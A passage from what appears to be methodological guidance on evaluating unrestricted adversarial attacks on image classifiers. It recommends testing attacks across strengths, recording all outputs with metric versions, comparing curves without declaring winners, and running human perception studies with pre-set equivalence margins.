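5. Run each attack over a range of strengths, including some at which viewers barely notice anything. Unrestricted attacks have no cap, but most have some setting that makes them stronger or weaker. An attack without one gives a single point, which can still lie above or below another attack's curve.

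6. Record every image, including failures, with its scores and whether it fooled the network. Score random noise and a few harmless edits in the same way, and name the program and version behind each metric.

7. Plot the curves, then give the numbers at the comparison point from step 2. If the curves cross, say where, and don't declare an overall winner.

8. Show people the images at the comparison point, mixed with untouched ones. Anyone who wants to call the changes invisible needs an equivalence test with a margin fixed beforehand.

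Most papers will skip the last step. *SCOOTER*'s crowd studies cost about $293 per attack, so it is hard to argue that the step is unaffordable. A paper that leaves it out can still honestly report its curves as measured distortion, as RAID does.
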